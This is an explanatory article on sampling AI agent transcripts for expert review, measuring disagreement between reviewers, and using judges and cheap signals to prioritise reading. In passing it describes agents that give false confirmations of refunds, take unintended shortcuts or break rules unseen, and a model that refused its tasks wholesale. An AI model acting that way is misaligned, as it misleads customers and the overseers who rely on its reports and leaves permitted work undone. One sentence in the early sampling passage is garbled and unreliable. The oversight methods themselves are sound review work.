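# Choosing which AI transcripts a small expert team should review when reviewers disagree

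## Why a small team must choose which transcripts to read

In transcript review, people read logged records of an AI system's work and assess them against written criteria. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use it to catch harmful or mistaken behaviour, learn how common that behaviour is, and correct the automated checks that cover the transcripts people don't read. A busy system produces far more transcripts than a few experts can read, so what they learn depends heavily on which ones they pick.

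A transcript is the record of one conversation or one agent run. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools (a database, a web browser, a code interpreter) until it stops. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a transcript typically contains the initial instruction, the agent's comments, its tool calls and the tools' output. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also lists timestamps, token counts, error codes and sometimes the model's written reasoning.

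Reviewers need most of the transcript because the final result can hide a fault. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that two runs can end identically even if one broke a rule along the way, and that reviewers must see an agent's full instructions to tell whether it cheated. They went through the logs of a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks that the scores alone had not revealed. Removing those tasks raised the average score on a strict measure (success in all five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%.

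Reviewers are human experts, and judges are language models that label transcripts automatically. Both use a rubric, the written criteria for deciding on a label. A review produces a label (failure or not), a reason for it, and sometimes a severity. Dubois and colleagues list several forms a label can take, including yes or no, "none, partial, critical", and a scale from 0 to 5. Detail beyond a yes or no matters when failures differ in kind. Kirgis and colleagues note that a coding agent that makes a syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of the code have both failed, but with very different consequences.

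Reviewers may be the researchers, hired annotators or subject specialists, and specialists are the scarcest. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses, while about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. Even such specialists sometimes disagree on a label.

### Too much to read, and limits on who may read it

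The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran agents built on nine models on 71 cybersecurity puzzles, with ten attempts per model and puzzle, which produced 6,390 transcripts. Most had between 100 and 800 messages, and many had more than 10,000 words. Reading 10,000 words takes 40 minutes at 250 words a minute, so one person would need more than two working years to read 6,390 transcripts of that length.

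The institute's researchers instead read a sample of failed attempts from ten puzzles, noted what looked odd, and then searched more widely with message counts, keywords and a second language model. While reading, they noticed that one model tended to refuse its tasks. They then found that about 30% of that model's transcripts were some 800 messages long, and that 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were variants of an apology for not complying. The model's success rate did not reflect its skill, because it had made no attempt at nearly a third of the work.

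Ten transcripts drawn at random from that model's runs would contain no example of a habit that common only about 3% of the time, but they would contain no example of a fault that occurs in one transcript out of 200 95% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that their manual review was limited because it had no sampling procedure that would put a statistical bound on how common a feature was.

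Hiring more readers is only a partial solution, because the transcripts contain people's private affairs. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

Companies' privacy promises also limit which transcripts their staff can review. By default, Anthropic bars employees from reading consumer conversations unless the user consents when sending feedback or the reader is one of the designated staff who enforce its usage policy. When users let the company improve its models with their chats, it removes the link to their identity before any review and gives access to a small number of staff, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data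 into my chats with Claude*. Google promises business customers that no one outside their organisation will review their content for model training without permission. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes a stricter plan, in which automated systems would detect safety problems and only serious misuse and critical risks might reach a small, vetted team of people.

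These rules affect the statistics as well as the staffing. If reviewers may open only conversations that users attached to feedback, their findings describe users who send feedback, who may well be unhappier than the rest. A team that sees only conversations that an automated detector escalates can check the detector's alarms but cannot learn what the detector misses.

### A deployment with fixed numbers

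A hypothetical company has an AI agent that answers customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. The company logs 100,000 transcripts a week, and its review team can choose from this whole pool. The team has three reviewers, who each complete 100 reviews in a 40-hour week, or one every 24 minutes. The weekly review budget is therefore 300 reviews, and reviewing the same transcript twice uses two of them. Reading the whole pool once would take 1,000 reviewers working at this rate.

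A judge scores every transcript before the team starts and flags 5,000 as likely failures. It is a useful judge and a flawed one:

| | Transcripts | Failures | Share that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 5,000 | 1,500 | 30% |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | 475 | 0.5% |
| Whole pool | 100,000 | 1,975 | 1.975% |

The failure rate, meaning the share of transcripts in the pool that are failures under the rubric, is thus 1.975%. The team can see how many transcripts the judge flagged, but would have to read every transcript to fill in the other two columns. Of the 5,000 flags, 3,500 are false alarms, and nearly a quarter of all failures are among the transcripts the judge did not flag.

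### Three aims for the same 300 reviews

The team could spend its week finding failures, estimating the failure rate, or improving the judge. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) treats these as separate mathematical problems, each with its own best choice of what to label.

For finding failures, the ideal selection would be 300 transcripts that all contain one. The team cannot know which those are, but it can expect to find about 90 failures by reading 300 flagged transcripts, compared with about six by reading 300 at random. Each failure found may lead to a corrected refund or a repaired tool. Kirgis and colleagues observe that a handful of confirmed incidents may be enough for this kind of monitoring. When incidents are rare, a person can check each alarm, so the search should above all avoid misses.

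Garnett and colleagues show that opening the transcript most likely to be a failure is the right policy for the last review of the week, but not necessarily for earlier ones. In their simplest example, with illustrative numbers, two transcripts are near-copies, so either both are failures or neither is, and the chance that both are is 30%. A third, unrelated transcript has a 40% chance of being a failure. A reviewer with two reviews left who always picks the most likely failure reads the third transcript and then one of the copies, and expects to find 0.7 failures. Opening one of the copies first raises the expectation to 0.88, because if it is a failure, the other copy is too, and if it is not, the reviewer can still read the third transcript.

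Reading only flagged transcripts defeats the second aim, estimating the failure rate. A manager who saw 90 failures in 300 reviews and reported a failure rate of 30% would overstate it by a factor of 15. The ideal selection for this aim leaves the least uncertainty about how many failures the whole pool contains. Garnett and colleagues pursue it by picking the most informative cases and using a statistical model to fill in the others, so their estimate is only as good as the model. It is safer to give every transcript a known, non-zero chance of being chosen, called its selection probability, so that the estimate does not depend on the model being right.

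In its mental-health work, OpenAI tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that error rates on this set do not represent ordinary traffic. It needs such a set because real cases are rare. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so someone who read 300 random messages would have about a 3% chance of finding even one.

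For improving the judge, the ideal selection is the 300 transcripts whose labels would most reduce the judge's errors on the transcripts the team will never read. It is useful to find an outrageous refund that the judge flagged with full confidence, but labeling it does little to improve the judge. Labels on borderline cases and confident mistakes help more. The judge made 3,975 mistakes this week, counting both false alarms and misses, but nobody knows which transcripts they are. Pursuing the other two aims may not help find them or improve the judge. Garnett and colleagues warn that labels which serve a search or a survey very well can leave the underlying model uncertain or wrong over large parts of the material.

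The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has faced the same conflict for decades. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes its two kinds of audit. Operational audits aim to recover money from returns that a risk model scores as suspicious. The IRS also audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, drawn within groups of similar taxpayers, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide. Only the random audits supply training data for the risk model, so they also help the IRS choose which returns to target. They still look wasteful to anyone hunting for fraud, and critics object that they burden honest taxpayers.

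Henderson and colleagues used past audit data to test whether one selection of tax returns could both raise money and produce an accurate national estimate. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted yield raised plenty of money but badly biased the estimate. Adding even a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias, but was not guaranteed to remove it.

### What a random sample of 300 can establish

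The simplest way to estimate the failure rate is simple random sampling, in which the team ignores the judge and draws 300 transcripts from the pool, each with the same selection probability of 0.3%. On average, the sample will contain 15 flagged and 285 unflagged transcripts, with about six failures among them. Six out of 300 is 2%, very close to the true rate. Another draw from the same week might contain four failures, or nine, purely by chance, and this variation is called sampling error.

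The standard error measures its usual size: it is the standard deviation of the estimates that repeated draws would give. For a share p estimated from n random transcripts, the formula is

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.01975 and n = 300, the standard error is 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points, which is large compared with a rate of 2%. Even if the agent behaves the same way every week and the reviewers never mislabel anything, about one week in sixteen will have two or fewer failures, an apparent rate of at most 0.7%, and about one in thirteen will have ten or more, an apparent rate of at least 3.3%. A manager watching the chart would mistake this random variation for real changes in the agent.

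The textbook 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. The team does not know the true failure rate p, so it uses its own estimate to calculate the standard error. Six failures in 300 give a range from 0.4% to 3.6%. The 95% means that if the team drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) says that people commonly misread this as a 95% chance that one particular interval contains the true rate.

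Bowyer and colleagues also show that the textbook interval is unreliable on small samples. If the team found no failures in its 300 transcripts, the formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval of no width, implying that all 100,000 transcripts were clean. In the paper's simulations with 100 data points, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The team's sample is larger, but six failures are still very few. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, among other remedies. This interval includes every failure rate that would make the observed count unsurprising, calculating the scatter separately for each rate. For six failures in 300, it runs from 0.9% to 4.3%, so the week's pool could hold anywhere from 900 to 4,300 failures.

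Halving the standard error takes four times as many reviews, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of reviews. The pool's size has little effect, so 300 random transcripts out of a million would give almost the same standard error as 300 out of 100,000. To know this company's failure rate to within half a percentage point either way, the team would need about 3,000 random reviews. That would take all of its reviewing time for ten weeks, leaving none for hunting failures or correcting the judge.

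## Why expert reviewers disagree and how disagreement is measured

The calculations so far have assumed that every review yields the right label, but experts often label the same text differently. In OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, physicians decide whether a model's answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. How a team should handle a disagreement depends on its cause.

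### Four sources of disagreement

A slip is a plain mistake by a reviewer. Suppose a customer asks for a $240 refund and the agent says it refunded the full amount, but a tool call 40 messages into the transcript shows a refund of $24. One reviewer notices the error, while another, who is tired, misses it and passes the transcript, then changes the label as soon as a colleague points to the line.

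Some disagreements remain after a second reading because the case is unclear. For example, a customer with two bookings asks the agent to "move us to the earlier flight", the agent changes the Friday booking, and the conversation ends. Whether the agent failed depends on which booking the customer meant, and the transcript doesn't show which.

In other transcripts, the facts are clear but the rubric can be read in two ways. Suppose a rule requires the agent to "confirm the price before changing a booking", and the agent writes that the change costs $60 and makes the change in the same step. A reviewer who takes "confirm" to mean "state" passes the transcript, and one who takes it to mean "get the customer's agreement" fails it.

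Reviewer severity is a stable tendency to call more, or fewer, transcripts failures than colleagues do. For example, a rubric might count "serious omissions" as failures, and an agent might issue a correct refund but forget to mention that the money will take ten days to arrive. Two reviewers both see the omission, but only the stricter one calls it serious. One such transcript is little evidence of either reviewer's severity. The difference is clearer when both review the same large random sample and one fails 4% of the transcripts while the other fails 2%.

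The remedies differ:

| Source | More training | A better rubric | More reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Helps somewhat, by teaching where faults hide | Little effect | A majority outvotes an isolated slip |
| Unclear case | Little effect | Can only set a convention, such as "label it unclear" | Reveal the split without settling it |
| Rubric with two readings | Helps if everyone learns the same reading | Removes the cause | Reveal how many hold each reading |
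| Reviewer severity | Helps somewhat | Helps if it gives examples on both sides of the line | Average it out only if the panel is varied |

For an unclear case, the best remedy may be more information, such as the customer's booking history. Borgohain and Mariathas found support for this in HealthBench. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the user's message lacked context or was unclearly worded. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases in which the only uncertainty was an open medical question, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no marked uncertainty. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

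### Whether a single right label exists

A vote count cannot distinguish a mistake from an honest difference of opinion. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) divide differences between labels into plausible variation, which carries information about the case, and error, which is noise, and the same set of labels can contain both. They also warn against the circular argument of treating differences between labels as proof that a task is subjective, then citing its subjectivity to explain those differences.

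Asking reviewers for their reasons helps to distinguish errors from legitimate disagreement. Gruber and colleagues point to work on language data in which annotators explained their labels and then judged in a second round whether the explanations were valid. In the refund example, a label based on "the agent refunded the full amount" is an error because that statement is false. A reviewer who fails the booking change because "the customer never agreed to the $60" has a true reason, even if a colleague has a good reason for passing it.

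Machine learning researchers have mostly assumed that each item has one true label, so they treat disagreement as a defect in the data, to be removed by voting, arbitration or clearer guidelines. Perspectivists instead treat several people's labels as a sample of the judgments in a population. On their view, the spread of labels is the truth about the item, and a majority vote discards it. Gruber and colleagues favour replacing a bare "failure" label with a probability, such as 0.7, or with a distribution of probabilities that also shows how firm the 0.7 is.

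The single-label view is plainly right about the $24 refund. It is less convincing for the unclear flight change, where a confident label would hide the fact that nobody knows the right answer. The $60 booking change falls in between, because the company can create a right answer by rewriting its rule. Reviewers may still think the rule is bad, but they can agree on whether the agent followed it.

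Three reviewers are too few to reliably measure how much experts disagree, even for perspectivists, who treat disagreement as information rather than error. If 70% of all qualified experts would fail a transcript, three experts drawn at random would all give the same verdict 37% of the time.

Reviewers who see two defensible answers usually have to pick one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one answer is defensible, and trace it to missing context or an incomplete definition of what people are rating. They compare forced-choice ratings, in which the rater picks one option, with response sets, in which the rater selects every option they consider reasonable.

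Suppose 100 experts label the $60 booking change, and 40 choose "failure" and 60 choose "pass". The group may be divided, with 40 experts who consider only "failure" defensible and 60 who consider only "pass" defensible. Or it may be undecided, with 80 who consider both defensible and split evenly, and 20 who accept only "pass". The forced choices are the same in both cases, but "failure" is a reasonable label to 40% of the divided group and 80% of the undecided one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal which options raters consider reasonable only if the task is fully specified, meaning that raters are told what to do when several options seem right. One way to do this is to add a "maybe" option for raters to use whenever both yes and no are reasonable.

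The lost information matters when a team uses human labels to choose a judge. A judge may resolve doubtful cases differently from people, so the judge that best matches people's forced choices may not be the one that best matches what they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that selecting a judge by forced-choice agreement could yield one that performed 31% worse than the judge selected with response sets. However, they had no response sets from the human raters and simulated them under a range of assumptions, so the 31% is a possible loss rather than a typical one. Whatever the size of the loss, the company can easily add a "both defensible" box to its review form and decide separately whether such transcripts count as failures.

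### Raw agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1

Raw agreement is the share of transcripts to which two reviewers give the same label. It flatters them when failures are rare, because two people who pass everything agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they usually do. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

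Suppose reviewers A and B at the hypothetical company spend a week and a half reading the same 150 transcripts, drawn at random from the pool. These transcripts form an overlap set, a set that two or more reviewers label independently so that the team can measure disagreement. Labeling this set takes 300 reviews, which is the whole team's weekly budget.

| | B: failure | B: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
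| A: failure | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A: pass | 2 | 145 | 147 |
| Total | 3 | 147 | 150 |

A and B agree on 146 of the 150 transcripts, or 97.3%. Each of them fails 2%, so chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.1%. Kappa is the share of the remaining 3.9 percentage points that they gained, which is (0.9733 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or only 0.32. Of the five transcripts that at least one reviewer failed, both reviewers failed just one.

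Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here 4 in 150, or 2.7%. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all 300 labels were pooled and reassigned at random, here 3.9%. Alpha is 0.32, the same as kappa to two decimals. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026) explain in *KαLOS finds Consensus* that alpha has the advantage of working for any number of reviewers and allowing for transcripts that some of them did not label. They add that agreement measures whether labels are consistent, not whether they are correct.

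Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of transcripts each reviewer fails, averaged across the two reviewers. As failures become rarer, this chance agreement falls, whereas kappa's rises. In the example, π is 0.02, chance agreement is 3.9%, and AC1 is 0.97.

Researchers call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, ran into it when 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms from human and AI-written peer reviews. Two scientists independently assessed 908 of the criticisms:

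| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Does it have enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The scientists agreed most on significance when agreement was measured by kappa, but least when it was measured by AC1. Kim and colleagues chose AC1 as their main measure because the labels were so lopsided. *AVCORP* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two annotators passed all 200 of the reasoning records they checked and a judge passed 199. Each annotator had 99.5% agreement with the judge but a kappa of exactly zero. Kappa between the two annotators was undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

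A high AC1 can be just as misleading. If A and B had each failed three transcripts but agreed on none of them, raw agreement would still have been 96% and AC1 would have been 0.96. Kappa would have been slightly negative, which should be more informative to a manager who wants to know whether the reviewers recognise the same failures. But kappa is unstable with so few failures. If A and B had shared two failures instead of one, with each still failing three transcripts, kappa would have risen from 0.32 to 0.66. The team should therefore publish the four counts alongside any coefficient.

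In practice, the set of answers scored by several reviewers can be even smaller. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), only 82 of 449 answers had more than one reviewer, and any two reviewers had between 11 and 22 answers in common. Reviewers agreed 74% of the time on whether an answer was free of hallucinations, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several reviewers, was negative.

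### How well experts agree in practice

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 HealthBench physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a model's answer and one of 34 criteria. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in judgments and the individual physician for 2.4%, which suggests that how strict each physician was mattered little. Excluding seven physicians with outlying habits lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

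The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or the moment of judgment. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot show how much was due to slips and how much to ambiguity. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists saw the same biopsies twice and, on borderline samples, repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. A review team can run the same check by putting a few old transcripts back into a reviewer's queue. If the reviewer contradicts their earlier label, a stable difference with colleagues does not explain the change.

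Severity had a far larger effect in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session practising together and discussing their differences. The main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide and hallucinations than about responses on attention deficit disorder.

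On the scale for how well the AI made its limits clear, psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A had given a 4. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, because it counts a steady gap between two reviewers as disagreement. Interviews showed that the two psychiatrists used different standards. C gave high marks only if the AI explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if it did not pose as a therapist and suggested professional help. From the scores alone, C just looks like a severe reviewer.

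Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that better measurement cannot resolve. They also object to averaging, because a mean of 3 would represent neither psychiatrist's opinion. They are right that no rubric will make A and C agree on what an AI ought to do. But a rubric that specified whether an explicit reminder was required would probably have brought their labels on this scale much closer together.

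Other experts have reached much better agreement with tighter instructions. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among clinicians who rated the safety of simulated mental-health conversations. Their rubric's developers had narrowed the questions and arranged them in a fixed flow, but the rubric may not explain all of the improvement, because the conversations and the measure also differ from those of Jafari and colleagues. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), annotators discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines between two rounds of labelling. Both kappa and AC1 rose by 0.11 to 0.17, though a third doctor still had to settle the remaining disagreements.

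In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled a sample of 50 agent runs and refined the failure categories over five rounds, ending with a kappa of 0.85. New runs would be a stricter test of such a rubric, since reviewers who have debated the same examples may remember the labels they settled on.

Agreement on one question also doesn't reliably predict agreement on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored chatbots' emotional support and reached a weighted kappa of 0.80 on soothing but 0.40 on endorsing what the user said. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students who worked on agent safety labelled 50 unsafe agent runs. On average, they matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk and 67.3% for the type of failure, where the categories are more similar. A single agreement figure for a whole rubric may hide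 a rule that needs rewriting.

### Why prioritised transcripts misrepresent the pool

Agreement depends on the transcripts as much as on the people. The annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) marked the step at which an agent's run went decisively wrong. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 on one collection of runs and 0.674 on another with longer runs and more code. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians in HealthBench mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Part of this pattern arises automatically because they judged answer quality by the same physicians' votes, but a weaker pattern remained after they corrected for this.

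A team that sends its reviewers the most doubtful-looking transcripts will find a higher rate of disagreement than it would across the whole pool. Suppose reviewers A and B disagree on 20% of the 5,000 transcripts that the judge flagged and on 2% of the 95,000 that it did not. If the transcripts they both review are all flagged, they will report about 80% agreement. Across the whole pool, they would disagree on 1,000 flagged and 1,900 unflagged transcripts, so their agreement would be 97.1%.

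Kappa can be lower for the whole pool than for the flagged transcripts, even when raw agreement is far higher. If each reviewer fails 30% of the flagged transcripts, kappa among those is 0.52. If each also fails 1.1% of the unflagged ones, kappa for the whole pool is 0.42. So neither raw agreement nor kappa among the flagged transcripts can be used as the value for the whole pool.

Double-reading only the most blatant failures can produce the opposite error, making the reviewers look more consistent than they are. To describe the pool, the team should take the overlap set from the random baseline, the part of the review budget spent on transcripts drawn at random. But such a set contains very few failures, as the 150 transcripts showed. The team can also include more flagged transcripts and correct for their higher selection probability.

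### The Dawid–Skene model

Agreement measures do not show which reviewer was right. The Dawid–Skene model, from 1979, is a way to estimate this from the labels alone. *Can We Trust This Evaluation* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes it as jointly estimating the hidden true labels and each annotator's confusion matrix, or error table. For a pass-or-fail label, a reviewer's error table can be summarized by two rates, which are how often the reviewer marks a true failure as a failure and how often they mark a true pass as a failure.

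The usual calculation goes back and forth between labels and reviewers:

1. Take the majority vote on each transcript as a provisional true label.
2. Compare each reviewer's labels with the provisional ones to fill in that reviewer's error table, and calculate the overall failure rate.
3. Use the failure rate and the error tables to work out the probability that each transcript is a failure.
4. Put these probabilities in place of the provisional labels, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

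Suppose that 30% of the transcripts are failures. Reviewer A catches 95% of failures and wrongly fails 2% of good transcripts, while B and C each catch 70% and wrongly fail 20%. On one transcript, A says "pass" and the other two say "failure". If the transcript is a failure, the chance of this pattern is 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70, and if it is not, the chance is 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.20. Weighting these chances by 30% and 70% gives a 21% probability that the transcript is a failure, so the majority is probably wrong here because A is much more reliable than B and C.

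Such a result depends on the accuracy of the error tables, which a small team can hardly estimate. With three reviewers, the model has seven unknowns: the failure rate and two error rates for each reviewer. Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, whose shares add up to one, so the data provide only seven independent numbers, leaving none to test the model's assumptions. With two reviewers, there are five unknowns and only three independent numbers, so many solutions fit equally well.

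A small overlap set also makes each of those numbers imprecise. If all three reviewers read the same 50 random transcripts, which takes 150 reviews, they can expect to see one failure. That is too few to estimate how often each reviewer catches failures. Fifty flagged transcripts would contain about 15 failures. Even if the team knew which 15, its estimate for a reviewer who catches 80% of failures would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. The model also has to infer which transcripts are failures, which adds uncertainty.

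The model also assumes that, given the true label, reviewers make mistakes independently of one another. A shared blind spot breaks this assumption. Suppose the agent tells customers that their refunds are on the way when the payment tool has returned an error, and none of the three reviewers opens tool results, so all three pass every such transcript. With the error tables above, the model assigns each of these transcripts a 0.3% probability of failure and counts each reviewer's miss as a correct label.

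Ba and colleagues observed confident errors of this kind in panels of language-model judges, which may share training data and biases. In one test, 17 models voted on answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and the majority was wrong about 23% of the time. On the half of the questions where the Dawid–Skene model was most certain, the majority was still wrong 9% of the time. Human experts differ from language models, but three colleagues who trained together on one rubric may well overlook the same things.

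Ambiguity causes a related problem, because the model allows only one true label per transcript. If B and C read "confirm the price" as "state the price" and A does not, the model will tend to count A's resulting disagreements as errors. Even a large overlap set would not correct this or reveal the unopened tool results. The team would need evidence from outside the panel, such as payment records, customer complaints or a ruling from whoever wrote the rule.

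## Cheap signals and automated judges that score transcripts before review

Before review, software can give every transcript a priority score that estimates how useful it would be to read. The cheapest scores come from counts and simple rules, and the most expensive come from several language models that each process the whole transcript. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, timed a small word-based classifier at 1.19 milliseconds per transcript and a call to an automated judge at about four seconds. At those speeds, scoring the company's 100,000 transcripts one after another would take about two minutes with the classifier and more than four and a half days with the judge. Judge calls can run in parallel, but the company pays for each one.

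### Metadata and rules

A rule turns the message counts, error codes and tool calls in a transcript into a number or a flag, such as "three identical calls in a row". Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling transcripts that hit a token limit or a tool error. They also suggest reading successful runs that were suspiciously short, because the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

Transcript length means different things in different kinds of work, which complicates the obvious first rule of reading the longest transcripts. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested this rule on 660 runs of τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline or retail customers and a program checks the final state of the database. They measured each score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than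 a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 means successes tend to score higher than failures.

| Score | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |

Failing runs were longer than successful ones on airline tasks but slightly shorter on retail tasks, so a team that read the longest retail transcripts first would have found fewer failures than one that chose at random. The hypothetical company's agent both changes bookings and issues refunds, so the company would need a separate length threshold for each task.

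Detecting repeated calls gave an AUROC of 0.670, and checking for tool errors gave 0.684 on a smaller set of runs. These rules miss failures that involve no repeated calls or tool errors. In most of the failed runs in this test, the agent stopped before finishing the task, which can happen without either.

Keyword rules can also miss relevant transcripts. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals by searching agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few, but manual reading turned up clear refusals that contained no obvious keyword.

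### What users do

A customer who rephrases a request, corrects the agent or asks for a human provides evidence that tool logs lack. Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, combine such evidence with signs from the tool calls. They sort it all into seven types, which software can detect without calling a language model:

| Group | Signal | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Misalignment | The user rephrases, corrects the agent or restates a condition |
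| Interaction | Stagnation | The agent gives near-duplicate replies or circular explanations |
| Interaction | Disengagement | The user asks for a human or gives up |
| Interaction | Satisfaction | The user says thanks or "that worked" |
| Execution | Failure | A tool call produces nothing usable |
| Execution | Loop | The agent repeats a call, or a cycle of calls, without progress |
| Environment | Exhaustion | A rate limit, an outage or a full context window |

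The software detects interaction signals by matching phrases in the user's messages, allowing for typos, and by comparing nearby messages to catch rephrasing that contains none of those phrases. It detects loops by looking for repeated calls with identical or steadily changing inputs. It then gives each transcript a combined score, which favours transcripts with one or more signals. The score includes satisfaction because developers can learn from good runs too, and leaves out exhaustion because developers learn little about the agent's decisions from an outage.

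User behaviour is a poor guide when the user is wrong about what happened. A customer may ask for a human after the agent refuses a refund that the rules forbid, or thank the agent after believing a false confirmation.

### The "Signals" experiment

Chen and colleagues tested their score on public τ-bench transcripts. They selected 100 at random, 100 with a length filter (at least ten user messages) and 100 using their signals. Three expert annotators labelled all 300 in one shuffled queue, without knowing how each had been selected. A transcript counted as informative if at least two annotators judged that it contained enough concrete evidence for a developer to form at least one plausible idea for improving the agent.

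| Selection | Informative | Among failed runs | Among successful runs | Adjusted for the share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 82% | 96.2% of 52 | 66.7% of 48 | 77.6% |
| Length filter | 74% | 84.3% of 70 | 50.0% of 30 | 62.7% |
| Random | 54% | 75.7% of 37 | 41.3% of 63 | 54.0% |

Reviewers needed 1.22 labels per informative transcript with signals and 1.85 with random selection, so signals were 1.52 times as efficient. Their eight-point lead over the length filter was much less certain, because a gap at least that large would appear about 23% of the time even if the two methods were equally good (p = 0.232). The overall rates therefore do not establish that seven types of signal beat a length filter that takes one line of code.

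The adjusted rates are more favourable to signals. Failed runs were more often informative, and the length filter picked many of them, so Chen and colleagues reweighted each method's results to match the random sample's mix of 37% failed and 63% successful runs. For signals, this gives 0.37 × 96.2% + 0.63 × 66.7% = 77.6%. The adjusted lead over the length filter is 15 points, about twice its standard error, but the filter's figure depends heavily on 30 successful runs. The advantage of signals is plausible, and a larger experiment could settle whether it is real.

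The gain also varied by domain. On airline tasks, all three methods had rates between 86% and 96%, which left little room for improvement. On retail tasks, the rates were 78% for signals, 66% for the length filter and 35% for random selection.

The annotators agreed only moderately on which transcripts were informative, with an AC1 (a chance-corrected measure of agreement that suits lopsided labels) of 0.477. Of the 210 transcripts that a majority called informative, 80 had only two votes out of three. The strictest annotator called 57% of the transcripts informative, and the most lenient 74%. Because every annotator labelled every transcript blind, this difference in severity should not have favoured any one method, but a different panel could have raised or lowered all three rates.

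Chen and colleagues think the annotators understood the question the same way but had different thresholds for calling a transcript informative. As evidence, they report that on the 130 transcripts all three called informative, the annotators agreed well on the main reason (AC1 of 0.829). But those transcripts were probably the clearest ones, so agreement on them does not rule out deeper differences about the rest.

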